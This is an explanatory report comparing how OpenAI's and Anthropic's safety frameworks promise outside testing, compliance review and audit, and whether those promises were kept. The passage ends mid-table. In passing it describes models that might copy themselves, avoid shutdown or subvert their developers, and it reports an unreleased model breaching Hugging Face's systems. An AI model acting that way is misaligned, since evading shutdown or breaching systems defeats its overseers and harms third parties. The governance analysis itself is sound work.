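# Promises of outside expert review and independent audit in AI developers' safety frameworks

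## What does it mean for outsiders to review an AI developer's safety work?

Companies that build the most capable AI models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on how they will find and limit the severe risks those models could bring, such as help with making biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks, or AI systems that escape human control. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. Mostly, a company's own staff write the rules, run the tests and interpret the results, and its executives decide whether to release the model. Many companies have therefore promised that outsiders will check some of this work. These outsiders include private testing organisations, academic experts, auditors, and government institutes such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards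 and Innovation (CAISI). Both the checks and the promises can vary widely.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, came up with the idea of a safety framework in 2023, and Anthropic published the first one that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies that had published one by December 2025.

### How a safety framework works

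The safety work starts with a threat model, a plausible route from an AI system to a catastrophe, such as a person with basic laboratory training using a chatbot to make a known pathogen. The company uses the threat model to set a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which it will add protections. OpenAI set its "High" threshold for biology, in the 2025 version of its safety framework that METR excerpted, at a model that gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating known biological or chemical threats, compared with the tools available in 2021.

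Staff then run capability evaluations, which test whether the model can do the dangerous thing. A fair test must draw out the most the model can do, because a determined attacker would. So companies may test a version that rarely refuses, give it software tools, or train it further on the task. The company carries on as before unless the results reach the threshold, in which case its framework requires safeguards such as filters on harmful requests, limits on who gets access, and tighter protection of the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy and run).

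The last step is the release decision. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations to the leadership, and a committee of the board can delay a release, according to OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (February 2025). Microsoft leaves the decision to executive officers, Amazon to senior leadership, and Cohere to its chief scientist. METR found conditions for stopping a deployment in nine of the twelve frameworks and for stopping development in eight, but each company judges for itself whether those conditions have arisen.

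Much can go wrong in this process without anyone outside the company noticing. The company may set the threshold too high, run the test half-heartedly, or try its filters only against easy attacks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) point out in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* that board members and employees on other teams may also be unable to tell whether the people running the framework follow it.

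### What outsiders can check

An outsider could review any of six things, and a company that invites review of one does not necessarily allow review of the others.

- The model's capabilities: can it walk a novice through making a pathogen?
- The safeguards: can a skilled attacker get past the filters, or steal the weights?
- The accuracy of reported results: did the company run the tests it described, on the model it released, and get the scores it published?
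- The overall risk judgement: given all the evidence, does a conclusion such as "the risk is very low" follow?
- Compliance with the framework: did the company run its tests on schedule and send the report to the people it had named?
- The framework's adequacy: if the company followed every line of it, would the risk be acceptable?

Homewood and colleagues distinguish compliance, which is whether a company follows its safety framework, from adequacy, which is whether the framework is good enough. A company that has committed to a biology test that is far too easy can comply fully by running it before each release, yet learn nothing from the results. Another company may have an excellent framework and ignore it.

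### Testing, review, compliance review and audit

Four kinds of outside check recur in companies' promises. In outside testing, people who do not work for the developer run tests on a model or its safeguards. In an outside review, they read the developer's evidence and reasoning and judge whether the conclusions follow. A compliance review checks whether the company followed its own framework, regardless of whether the framework is good. An audit independently checks a developer's claims or conduct against a stated standard, with access to non-public information.

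| | Outside testing | Outside review | Compliance review | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Testers often rely on the company for access, sometimes for money | The company usually picks the reviewers | The company hires the reviewer | Formal rules on conflicts of interest, where the profession is mature |
| Access | Anything from the public product to a version without safeguards | The company's reports, with or without redactions | Anything from organisation charts to staff interviews and system logs | Deep access to non-public information |
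| Standard applied | The testers' own methods, or ones agreed with the company | Expert judgement | The company's own framework | A stated standard, such as a law, an industry norm or the company's specific claims |
| Freedom to publish | Depends on the contract | Depends on the contract | Anything from silence to a detailed report | Normally a report with a formal conclusion, sometimes in summary |
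| Effect on the decision | Evidence for the company to weigh | Advice | None, unless the company agreed beforehand to wait | None by itself; laws, insurers or customers may attach consequences |

Access matters most for testing. A tester who has only the public product, and sees it refuse a question about pathogens, learns something about the filter but little about what the model knows. Yet *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that as of December 2025 most outside evaluators had the same access as ordinary users. A few, chiefly government institutes, had more. A compliance review requires different material. A reviewer can confirm from an organisation chart that a safety officer exists, but needs emails, minutes or interviews to find out whether that officer saw the test results before launch.

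Companies have a reason to limit what they show reviewers. If reviewers learn how a company protects its model weights, that knowledge could also leak through them. Homewood and colleagues cite a count of 247 security incidents that third parties caused at public companies between 2000 and 2020. They suggest precautions already used elsewhere, such as secure reading rooms and logs of every file a reviewer opens.

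A lack of independence is harder to fix, because the people who understand these models best tend to already work with the companies. Homewood and colleagues rated evaluation firms such as METR high on AI expertise and low on experience of compliance reviews. They rated the Big Four accounting firms the reverse, and proposed pairing the two. Either kind of firm may want to keep a large client happy, and a firm that also sells model evaluations to the company has a further conflict of interest.

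After an outside review, a company could disclose nothing, announce only that the review took place, publish a summary, or publish a detailed report with the fixes it plans. Keeping the findings secret may let staff talk more freely, but the public then has to take the result on trust. The World Association of Nuclear Operators, for example, keeps its review findings confidential, though a power plant may disclose that it has had a review.

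Depending on these choices, a "third-party compliance review" can be limited or demanding. In the "minimalist" option in Homewood and colleagues' scheme, an accounting firm reads high-level documents at a time the company chooses, and the company then publicly acknowledges the review but delays nothing. The term would also accurately describe an annual review in which accountants and technical experts examine internal systems and the company holds back a release until it has fixed the main failures.

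"Audit" is the most demanding of the four terms and the one people use most loosely. Homewood and colleagues avoid it for voluntary checks because audits tend to be more formal and give more assurance, and compliance audits tend to concern legal duties. Brundage and colleagues, who propose a scale of assurance levels for audits, wrote in January 2026 that auditing of frontier developers, in the full sense they give the term, did not yet exist. Narrower audits do exist, such as the one behind Anthropic's accredited certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. To earn the certificate, a company must satisfy an outside assessor about its management processes, but the certificate does not establish whether a particular model is safe to release.

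### Four grades of promise

Promises with the same content can bind a company to different degrees. A firm promise has no condition that the company controls. A triggered promise commits the company to act once a stated condition is met. Under a discretionary promise, the company may act, or will act if it judges that to be warranted or feasible. An exploratory statement commits it only to considering something or working towards it.

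Suppose a developer wants to promise outside testing for biological risk. A firm promise might read: "Before we release a new model, an independent laboratory will test whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and we will publish the laboratory's report." The company would break this promise if it released a model without the test or didn't publish the report. But it would still choose the laboratory, could give it only two days with the public version of the model, and could release the model whatever the results. It could also use the model internally for months before any test, because the promise covers only release.

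A triggered version of the promise might read, "If a new model scores above 60% on our biology test, then before we release it an independent laboratory will test whether it can help a novice make a biological weapon, and we will publish the laboratory's report." This doesn't require the company to do anything for a model that scores 60% or less. The company also decides whether the trigger has been met. A weak effort to draw out the model's abilities could leave the score at 55%, and if nobody runs the biology test, the condition is never met. A trigger that outsiders can observe would solve most of this problem.

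If the promise instead opens with "Where we judge it warranted and feasible," it is discretionary. The company can then skip both the laboratory and the report for every model it releases, without explaining why. To show a breach, a critic would have to prove that the company privately judged a test warranted and feasible but skipped it anyway.

The company could satisfy the exploratory version, "We are exploring how independent laboratories could test whether our models can help a novice make a biological weapon", by holding one meeting. It could then drop the idea without breaking its word, even if no laboratory had run a test or written a report.

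In real frameworks, a discretionary promise can be worded like a triggered one. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI wrote that if it deems deeper testing warranted, it will work with third parties to evaluate the model "when available and feasible". OpenAI decides whether that condition holds, so the promise is discretionary. A single item can also contain promises of different grades. In its May 2025 policy, Anthropic wrote that it "will" seek input from outside experts while developing and conducting its assessments, and in the next sentence that it "may" do so before making final decisions. Homewood and colleagues single out that "may" and recommend that companies replace such clauses with if-then commitments, which a reviewer can check.

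*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, 2025) scored twelve frameworks and found many commitments too vague for an outsider to determine whether the company had kept them. A company that adopted every leading practice already in use among its peers would have scored 51%, almost triple the median score.

A company can change even a firm promise by rewriting its framework, so any claim about what a company promises needs a date. METR's *Published company policies*, an index of frameworks, lists nine versions of Anthropic's policy since September 2023, five of them from 2026.

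### The White House and Seoul commitments

Promises of outside checks became industry-wide in July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, agreed to voluntary commitments with the Biden administration. Eight more joined later. In the official text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies commit to "internal and external red-teaming", meaning deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave, and to a testing regime "drawing on independent domain experts" for all major public releases in scope. The scope was limited to models more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any other model then released. The companies intended the commitments to last until regulation covering substantially the same issues came into force. KTVZ's *Leading AI companies commit to outside testing of AI systems* reported that officials spoke of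 a "bridge to regulation", and that this was the first time all of the companies had committed to let outside experts test their systems before release.

The fact sheet, which HSToday reprinted, describes security testing before release, carried out partly by independent experts. The numbered commitment is looser. The companies set no deadline for the outsiders' work and no minimum level of access, and they did not agree to take any particular action if a tester found a problem. They did agree to publish the results of adversarial testing in their own reports. The promise of some outside testing was firm, but each company could decide the details, and there was no audit clause.

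The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) announced on 21 May that sixteen companies had signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit, including Zhipu.ai of China and the Technology Innovation Institute of the United Arab Emirates. The companies reaffirmed their commitment to external red-teaming and promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

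AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), a copy in an archive of AI policy documents, reproduces the signatories' commitments in full. Under paragraph I, companies should consider both their own evaluations and outside ones "as appropriate, such as by independent third-party evaluators", home governments and other bodies. This is discretionary by the grades above. Under paragraph VIII, they must explain "how, if at all, external actors" help assess the risks of the models, the adequacy of the framework and the company's adherence to it. These assessments cover much of what an outsider could usefully check. But the firm duty is only to explain, so a company that said it involved no external actors would fully meet paragraph VIII. Paragraph VI, on accountability, covers only internal arrangements.

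The promise to publish a framework, by contrast, was firm and had a deadline, so anyone can see who missed it. As of December 2025, METR's index *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed ten of the original sixteen as having published a framework for severe risks. Mistral AI, Inflection AI, Zhipu and the Technology Innovation Institute had not published one. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for on-device AI.

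OpenAI and Anthropic have each published an account of how they meet these commitments, and most of what they report about outsiders concerns testing. In February 2025 OpenAI named METR and Apollo Research, another testing organisation, along with a network of outside experts and the US and British government institutes, which had tested its o1-preview and o1 models. It named nobody outside the company who checks whether the framework is adequate or whether OpenAI follows it. In July 2026 Anthropic listed testing by AISI, CAISI and METR, and added that its risk reports, periodic assessments of the overall risk from its models, are "subject to review by independent external parties". That month the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credited Anthropic with commitments to third-party audits, but listed "genuinely independent audits" among the elements sometimes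 missing from companies' updated frameworks.

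## What happened to OpenAI's promise of independent audits?

In the first version of its safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, promised that independent third parties would audit the test results behind its release decisions. The second version, from April 2025, has no such clause, and OpenAI did not include the removal in its list of changes. No audit under the clause seems to have become public. Outsiders still test OpenAI's models, but the company's current frameworks let it decide whether they do.

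### The scorecard and the 2023 audit clause

The auditors would have checked OpenAI's "scorecard", a regularly updated record of how dangerous its models were. The scorecard had a row for each of four kinds of risk: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy, which covered a model acquiring resources, copying itself or doing AI research on its own. A fifth row was for risks nobody had thought of yet.

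Staff would rate each row low, medium, high or critical, once for the model without safeguards and once with them in place. The rating without safeguards would cover the most dangerous form of the model staff could produce, including versions they had trained further for a particular misuse. OpenAI planned to repeat the tests before, during and after training, including whenever the effective computing power behind a model had more than doubled.

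OpenAI would release a model only if its second rating was medium or below in every row, and would keep developing it only if that rating was high or below in every row. For biological weapons, a model rated medium gave useful help to people who were already experts, while one rated high could enable anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate course, to create a threat. If staff tested carelessly and rated a high model as medium, OpenAI could release something dangerous while following its own rules, though an independent auditor might catch the mistake.

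OpenAI wrote that the scorecard evaluations and the corresponding safeguards "will be audited by qualified, independent third-parties" to make sure it reported results accurately. The auditors could either reproduce the findings or review the methodology. OpenAI did not ask them to judge whether it followed the rest of the framework or had set the thresholds in the right place. They could have confirmed that a model was medium risk without assessing whether a medium-risk model was safe enough to release.

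OpenAI kept control of when audits would happen. Its internal Safety Advisory Group would set their frequency, and OpenAI's leadership or board could also request one. The leadership (the chief executive or a delegate) appoints the group's members and chair. On audits, the chair would make a recommendation, the leadership would decide, and the board could overrule them. OpenAI set no minimum frequency for audits, though in the same list it recommended safety drills (emergency rehearsals) at least once a year.

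OpenAI also did not promise to publish the audits. The board would be able to see the records, and employees would see them with some redactions. OpenAI had committed to audits but kept discretion over their timing, so an outsider would have struggled to prove a breach. If someone had asked in 2024 where the audit was, OpenAI could have answered that the Safety Advisory Group had not scheduled one yet.

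The beta gives two examples of the audits OpenAI had in mind. In one, a new model scores high for persuasion, staff add safeguards that bring it down to medium, and a third-party audit confirms this before release. In the other, staff forecast that a model will reach critical for cybersecurity within six months, and an audit confirms that the safeguards work before development goes that far. Both examples include the caveat "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found", so OpenAI evidently had doubts about the supply of auditors from the start.

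### The three texts compared

OpenAI published the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) on 15 April 2025. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published on 28 May 2026, explains how the company meets new legal requirements in California and the European Union. The new framework covers smaller disasters, starting at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI (2026) wrote in the announcement that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so the 2025 clauses stayed in force beside the new ones.

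| What outsiders would do | Beta (December 2023) | Version 2 (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit the reported test results | They "will", at times OpenAI sets. Firm on whether, discretionary on when | No clause | No clause |
| Evaluate the model's capabilities | OpenAI will "continue to enable" outside research and government access for model releases. Firm, with no minimum | If OpenAI deems deeper testing warranted, "when available and feasible". Discretionary | OpenAI "may" seek this. Discretionary |
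| Stress-test the safeguards | Only as part of the audit | If OpenAI deems it warranted and high-quality testers are available. Discretionary | OpenAI "may" seek this for models near or at a new risk tier. Discretionary |
| Give expert opinions to the Safety Advisory Group | No clause | The group "may opt" to ask. Discretionary | OpenAI "may" seek this. Discretionary |
| Audit information security | No clause | Regular third-party audits for models at the High threshold. Triggered | Outside audits and certification, as standing practice. Firm |
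| Assess the framework itself | No outside role | OpenAI reviews it yearly. Firm, but with no outside role | OpenAI assesses it yearly. Firm, but with no outside assessor named |

The 2025 clauses give OpenAI discretion at several stages of a model's review. Staff first run automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations, and send the results to the Safety Advisory Group in a Capabilities Report. The group can find that the model has crossed a threshold, find that it has not, or ask for a "deep dive", which may include laboratory studies, expert red-teaming or tests by outside evaluators. If the model is over the High threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, and the group judges whether the protections reduce the risk enough. The group then makes a recommendation, and the leadership makes the final decision, which the board can reverse. The leadership can also act without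 the group.

OpenAI may involve outsiders in three ways. They may evaluate a model during the deep dive, if OpenAI thinks the release warrants one and a suitable evaluator is available. Under similar conditions, they may also test the safeguards by attacking them, and OpenAI added that it "may seek this out in particular" for models above High. Finally, the Safety Advisory Group may ask outside experts, in biology for instance, for an independent opinion on the evidence it has received, which then becomes part of its analysis along with the other material.

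If a model crossed the High threshold for biology on the automated tests, OpenAI could test the safeguards with its own red team, judge them sufficient, and release the model before any outsider had tested it, tried to break the safeguards or read either report. This would comply with all three clauses. The group "retains discretion over when to request deep dive evaluations" even when automated tests indicate that a model may be near the higher Critical threshold.

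In section 5 of the 2026 document, OpenAI combined the three clauses into one, which says that it "may solicit and obtain input from external experts". That input may include independent evaluations, stress tests and opinions for the Safety Advisory Group. The change has limited significance because the decision was already OpenAI's. But the earlier clauses on evaluation and stress testing said that OpenAI "will" work with an outside tester once it had judged that a model warranted outside testing and a good tester was available. Section 5 has no such commitment. Elsewhere in the document, OpenAI says that outside experts inform its written justification for accepting a model's risks, but only "as available and appropriate".

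Section 7.2 contains a firmer commitment. OpenAI will assess at least once every twelve months whether the Frontier Governance Framework is adequate, and if it finds that it has failed to adhere to the European code, it will write and carry out a plan to correct the failure. The 2023 clause covered neither adequacy nor compliance, so this assessment has a broader scope than the audit did. But OpenAI conducts the assessment itself, and its legal department, which oversees changes to the framework, decides which factors to consider, such as new laws or new industry practice.

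### Did any audit take place?

OpenAI seems never to have published or announced an audit under the 2023 clause, which was in force for almost sixteen months. In February 2025, near the end of that period, OpenAI described how it was meeting its voluntary commitments. It named outside testers, as the previous section explained, but said that its own preparedness, safety research and platform safety teams carried out the framework. A private audit remains possible, since the beta required the company to show the records only to the board and employees.

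Outside tests of models such as o1 could arguably count as the promised audits if the testers repeated OpenAI's evaluations and compared the scores, since the 2023 wording was loose enough to include that. But testers who run their own evaluations produce a second set of results without checking OpenAI's. They may find that a model is weak at cyberattacks without learning whether OpenAI ran its own cyber tests properly or reported them accurately. In November 2025, OpenAI itself described third-party assessments as "additional evidence alongside our own assessments".

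When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it disclosed only that the model scored no higher than medium in any category of the scorecard. It added the rating for each category to the model's web page later. An outside auditor would have needed those ratings, and the tests behind them, before starting work.

OpenAI's list of changes for the 2025 version has twelve items, and none mentions audits. The list does mention safety drills, which appeared with audits in the beta's short list of accountability measures. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it was giving drills less priority because it preferred to test its safeguards continuously, but it gave no such explanation for audits. The list covers "key changes", and OpenAI did not claim it was complete, but a reader who relied on it would not have learned that the audit promise was gone.

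The blog post that came with the new version, OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), also doesn't mention audits. It does say that Capabilities Reports were "formerly known as" the Preparedness Scorecard. OpenAI thus dropped the audits but kept producing, under a new name, the results that auditors were supposed to check.

### The case for the rewrite

OpenAI gave four general reasons for rewriting the framework. More capable models would need safeguards that took longer to plan. Advances in reasoning let the company release better models more often, so it needed tests that could keep up. More companies were building frontier models, which made it important to share its latest thinking. The company had also learned from a year of using its own safety framework and seeing others use theirs. OpenAI did not present any of these as a reason for dropping audits. The need for tests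 that keep up with releases comes closest, because a full audit before every release could take longer than the gap between releases. But the 2023 clause never required an audit before every release, so OpenAI could have kept it and chosen a yearly audit of its methods.

A better defence is that the auditors would have been checking a weak test of the safeguards. To produce the second rating on the scorecard, staff reran the capability tests on the model with its safeguards switched on. If the model refused the dangerous questions, its score fell. That reveals little about how the safeguards would hold up against a determined attacker, who may spend weeks finding a way to stop the model refusing. In 2025 OpenAI called this approach "flawed" and replaced it with a separate assessment of each safeguard. An audit could have confirmed that staff had reported the old scores accurately, but the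 scores would still have been a poor guide to the risk. Version 2 does provide for outside stress tests, which address this weakness more directly.

The shortage of auditors also counts in OpenAI's favour. Brundage and colleagues found in January 2026 that full auditing of frontier developers did not yet exist. On this view, "when available and feasible" just states more candidly the caveat that OpenAI had attached to its examples in 2023. That is a fair point about 2025, but it does not explain why OpenAI gave up the commitment altogether. OpenAI could have promised to commission an audit once a qualified firm was willing to do one, and outsiders could have seen when such firms appeared.

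In the 2025 text, OpenAI also promised to disclose more than it had in the beta. For major releases, it would publish the scope of its testing, its evaluations in each category, its reasoning for the release and, for models beyond High, information about the safeguards. It may redact or summarise these to protect safety or intellectual property. This gives outside experts more to criticise without needing anyone's permission. But they cannot tell from a published summary whether the company left out an unfavourable result, and checking for such omissions was much of the purpose of the audit.

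### What the critics objected to

In *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on his site AI Lab Watch, Stein-Perlman called the 2025 version "clearly better but underspecified and totally inadequate, especially for misalignment risks", meaning risks from a model acting against its developer's intentions. He found the new structure more sensible and welcomed the attention to models that might misbehave while OpenAI was using them internally. But he said the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI had not said how confident it must be that its safeguards work.

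This objection would matter even if OpenAI restored the audit clause, because an auditor needs a standard to audit against. The test for releasing a High model is that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and two competent auditors could disagree about whether the same model passes. The 2023 ratings were crude, but an auditor could at least have checked whether a model met the written definition of medium.

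In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was glad that the beta version existed and thought it exceeded expectations, but he called it very vague and warned that it relied on the company honouring its spirit. The audit clause is a good example, since OpenAI could have followed its wording for years without hiring an auditor.

Much of the reaction in 2025 was about persuasion, which OpenAI had removed from the framework. *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), Fortune's article on the rewrite, made the removal the subject of its headline. OpenAI argued that persuasion did not meet its criteria for severe harm and often needed a response from society as a whole. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, Mowshowitz called this "entirely unpersuasive" and wrote that society might well have to respond too, but that this did not relieve OpenAI of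 responsibility. The removal also affected outside checks, because OpenAI had used a high persuasion score as its example of a result that a third party would audit before release. After April 2025, the framework provided for neither the score nor the audit.

The Frontier Governance Framework covers part of the subject again, as "harmful manipulation". OpenAI describes its approach there as exploratory and thinks monitoring after release may address the problem better than testing before it. The document gives an outside evaluator little to rely on for testing a new model for this risk before launch.

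The 2025 version also lets OpenAI adjust the safeguards it requires if a rival releases a comparably dangerous model without similar protections. OpenAI must first confirm what the rival has done, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the rival's, and it promises to share information supporting that claim. But OpenAI makes all these judgements itself, when it would be under commercial pressure to relax its safeguards, and no clause requires an outsider to confirm them.

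### Revisions up to December 2026

The Frontier Governance Framework has changed little since it came out. ConductAtlas (2026), a commercial service that tracks companies' policy pages, recorded only a reformatted page title in September. OpenAI has promised to publish any material change and its justification in a changelog within 30 days. If the same rule had applied to the Preparedness Framework in 2025, the company would probably have had to explain why it removed the audits, unless it regarded their removal as immaterial.

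On 18 August 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Separately, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported early evidence that another model, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

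Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to meet it. OpenAI had written in April 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model got that far. It had not promised this, and the update was still unfinished when OpenAI rated Astra under the existing framework. At the end of September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework still in preparation. The new framework would codify the use of structured safety documents, ideally "safety cases", which are evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new Preparedness Framework by early December.

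OpenAI has made a separate arrangement that comes closer to the 2023 idea than anything in the 2025 or 2026 frameworks. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) recounts that leading AI companies committed in September to giving outside evaluators access much like that of employees. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations for a pilot: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo, for example, will use internal records to check specific claims, such as the claim that training did not reward a model for subverting its developers.

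Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, called the partners credible and the investigations valuable, but argued that the terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged on 12 September. The agreements cover a first phase, and neither of OpenAI's frameworks requires a second.

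## Did Anthropic carry out the outside compliance review it promised?

Since October 2024, Anthropic has promised that a third party will review its compliance with its Responsible Scaling Policy about once a year. Two reviews would have been due by early December 2026. Anthropic does not appear to have published a report from either review, named a reviewer or given a date. It never promised to publish the reviews, so they may still have happened.

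### External audits for a level that did not exist yet

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely modelled on the US biosafety levels for laboratories handling dangerous organisms. Each level pairs a degree of dangerous ability with a set of precautions. ASL-1 was for systems that obviously could not cause a catastrophe, such as a chess program. Anthropic placed its own models at ASL-2, meaning they showed early signs of dangerous abilities but were too unreliable to be much use to an attacker. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, or that could act on their own to a limited degree. If Anthropic became able to train a model before it had the precautions for that model's level, it would pause.

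Anthropic offered only "an early guess" about ASL-4. A model at that level might be the main source of national security risk in an area such as biological weapons. It might be able to copy itself, gather resources and avoid shutdown indefinitely unless people made a focused effort to stop it. Or its weights might greatly help a malicious AI programme. A company with such a model would need security that made theft very expensive even for a state, and evidence that the model would not undermine its safety measures. Anthropic wrote that external audits "should" help others verify this.

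Anthropic called that list of measures a "possible sketch" and warned that its guesses about higher levels would probably look little like the final version. It did commit to defining ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model. It also made eight procedural commitments that applied at every level, but none provided for an outside compliance review. Instead, an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer would report to the board each quarter on how well the company was carrying out the policy.

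Anthropic never turned the sketch into a rule. In March 2025 it dropped its commitment to define each level's tests before reaching the level below, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). That May it still planned to explain the ASL-4 standards "in a future update". By version 3.4 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it had stopped listing specific controls for future levels. That version does mention auditors, but in a passage about the whole industry, where Anthropic suggests that independent bodies "might" review developers' safety arguments.

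### The promises of October 2024

Version 2.0, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), took effect on 15 October 2024 and contained the first promise of a compliance review:

> On approximately an annual basis, we will commission a third-party review

The review would assess whether Anthropic had kept the policy's "main procedural commitments", covering "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". Anthropic expected to revise the list of commitments because nobody had done such a review for a policy of this kind. Anthropic must commission a review, but it can choose the reviewer, decide what to show them and keep the result private. This discretion fits poorly with the clause's introductory sentence, which says Anthropic is making these commitments partly "to enable examination of our actions".

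Version 2.0 had three other outside checks. One was expert input, under the same "will" and "may" clauses that Anthropic kept in its May 2025 policy. Staff would write a Capability Report arguing that a model was safely below a threshold, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would decide whether they agreed. Experts inside and outside the company would then comment on the report and the decision, mainly to improve the methods for next time. On "high-stakes issues" the two executives would "likely" ask for comments before deciding. Anthropic could therefore have kept its promise even if an outside biologist told it that its test was far too easy only after the model was on sale.

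Anthropic also promised to notify "a relevant U.S. Government entity" if a model needed stronger protections than ASL-2. It did not say which agency, how soon, or what it would disclose.

The last check concerned the theft of model weights. To meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic had to develop plans for auditing its security programme. It expected these to include independent validation of its risk assessment, an audit of a sample of its controls to see whether they worked in practice, and regular attacks by renowned security testers. These checks would have examined whether the defences were effective, which the yearly review would not. But Anthropic was required only to develop plans, it wrote the weaker "expect" rather than "will", and the findings would go to its own management.

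The blog post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* criticised how much version 2.0 left to the company's judgement. It argued that decision-making procedures mattered more because Anthropic had replaced many specific requirements with general ones, but that these procedures amounted to little more than the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer deciding. It said strong third-party auditing would have been more ambitious.

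The shortage of qualified auditors is a partial defence, as it was for OpenAI, but a weaker one for the yearly review. Checking whether a company wrote its reports on time and sent them to the right people takes much less knowledge of AI, and the big accounting firms have plenty of experience with such work.

### What a procedural review can and cannot detect

Version 2.0 of the policy required a full assessment once a model reached four times the "effective compute" (a measure of training scale that also counts better algorithms) of the last model assessed, or after six months of other improvements. A reviewer with access to Anthropic's records could have checked whether staff noticed when a model reached either threshold, whether they wrote a Capability Report, and whether the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose Anthropic's directors, received the report before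 the company went ahead. The timing matters because a board that gets the report after the launch can't object in time. Outsiders can see almost none of this.

But a company can pass such a review even if its judgement of the risk is completely wrong. Suppose a developer's new model meets the criteria for a full assessment on 1 March. Over the next three weeks, staff give it 200 written questions about making a pathogen. The model gets 45% right, compared with 80% for experts, and staff conclude that it is well below the threshold for helping a novice. The executives approve the report, the board receives it on 2 April, and the model launches on 10 April with a published summary. A reviewer who arrives in the autumn finds every document on file, with the right dates and signatures, so the company passes.

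Suppose the questions tested textbook knowledge, but a novice's main difficulty is working out why an experiment failed. Suppose also that the model is excellent at this and nobody tested it. The developer should then have added stronger safeguards before the launch, but even an honest and thorough procedural review would not show this. Such errors are plausible. METR (2026) initially judged that one section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, a fault that a procedural review would not cover.

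Procedure can also be hard to separate from substance. Version 2.0 required "a compelling case" that staff had identified the most likely routes to catastrophe. A reviewer could check only that the report had a section on the subject, or could ask whether the case was compelling. The first reading is more likely because the review excludes "substantive outcomes". Where the policy was unintentionally ambiguous, Anthropic would follow the judgement of the Responsible Scaling Officer or the chief executive, so a reviewer might have to accept an interpretation from the people whose conduct was under review.

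### The lapses Anthropic reported in 2024

On the day version 2.0 took effect, Anthropic disclosed four ways it had not met the letter of version 1.0. It had found them by reviewing its own first year under the policy. Because this review was internal, it does not count as the first of the promised outside reviews.

- Staff completed the latest evaluations three days after the end of the three-month interval.
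- They replaced the placeholder tasks in the test of autonomous abilities without updating the policy, which on one reading they had to do.
- They left basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities out of some evaluations, such as taking the best of many attempts or having the model reason step by step.
- In one area of risk, they did not design the tests to establish the policy's sixfold safety buffer, which was supposed to give a warning well before a model became dangerous.

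Anthropic considered the risk minimal in every case, which is easy to believe about the three days. The missing techniques are more worrying because a weak test can make a dangerous model look safe, though Anthropic thought it unlikely that it had greatly underestimated its models. The promised outside review could have confirmed that the techniques were missing, but not whether their absence had led to such an error, since the review would cover only compliance.

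Anthropic responded partly by changing the rules. It extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led to rushed tests, and it dropped the fixed buffer because nobody could yet predict capabilities well enough to set one. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic itself had found the four breaches, judged how serious they were and rewritten the rules. An outside reviewer could at least have checked whether it had missed any breaches.

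### What version 3 kept, changed and left out

Anthropic (2026) announced version 3.0 on 24 February 2026, saying it wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The table compares the outside checks across versions, except for the formal review of risk reports, which has its own rules.

| Outside check | Version 1.0 (September 2023) | Version 2.0 (October 2024) | Version 3.4 (July 2026) |
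|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance review | No clause | By a third party, about once a year. Firm, with no duty to publish | The same |
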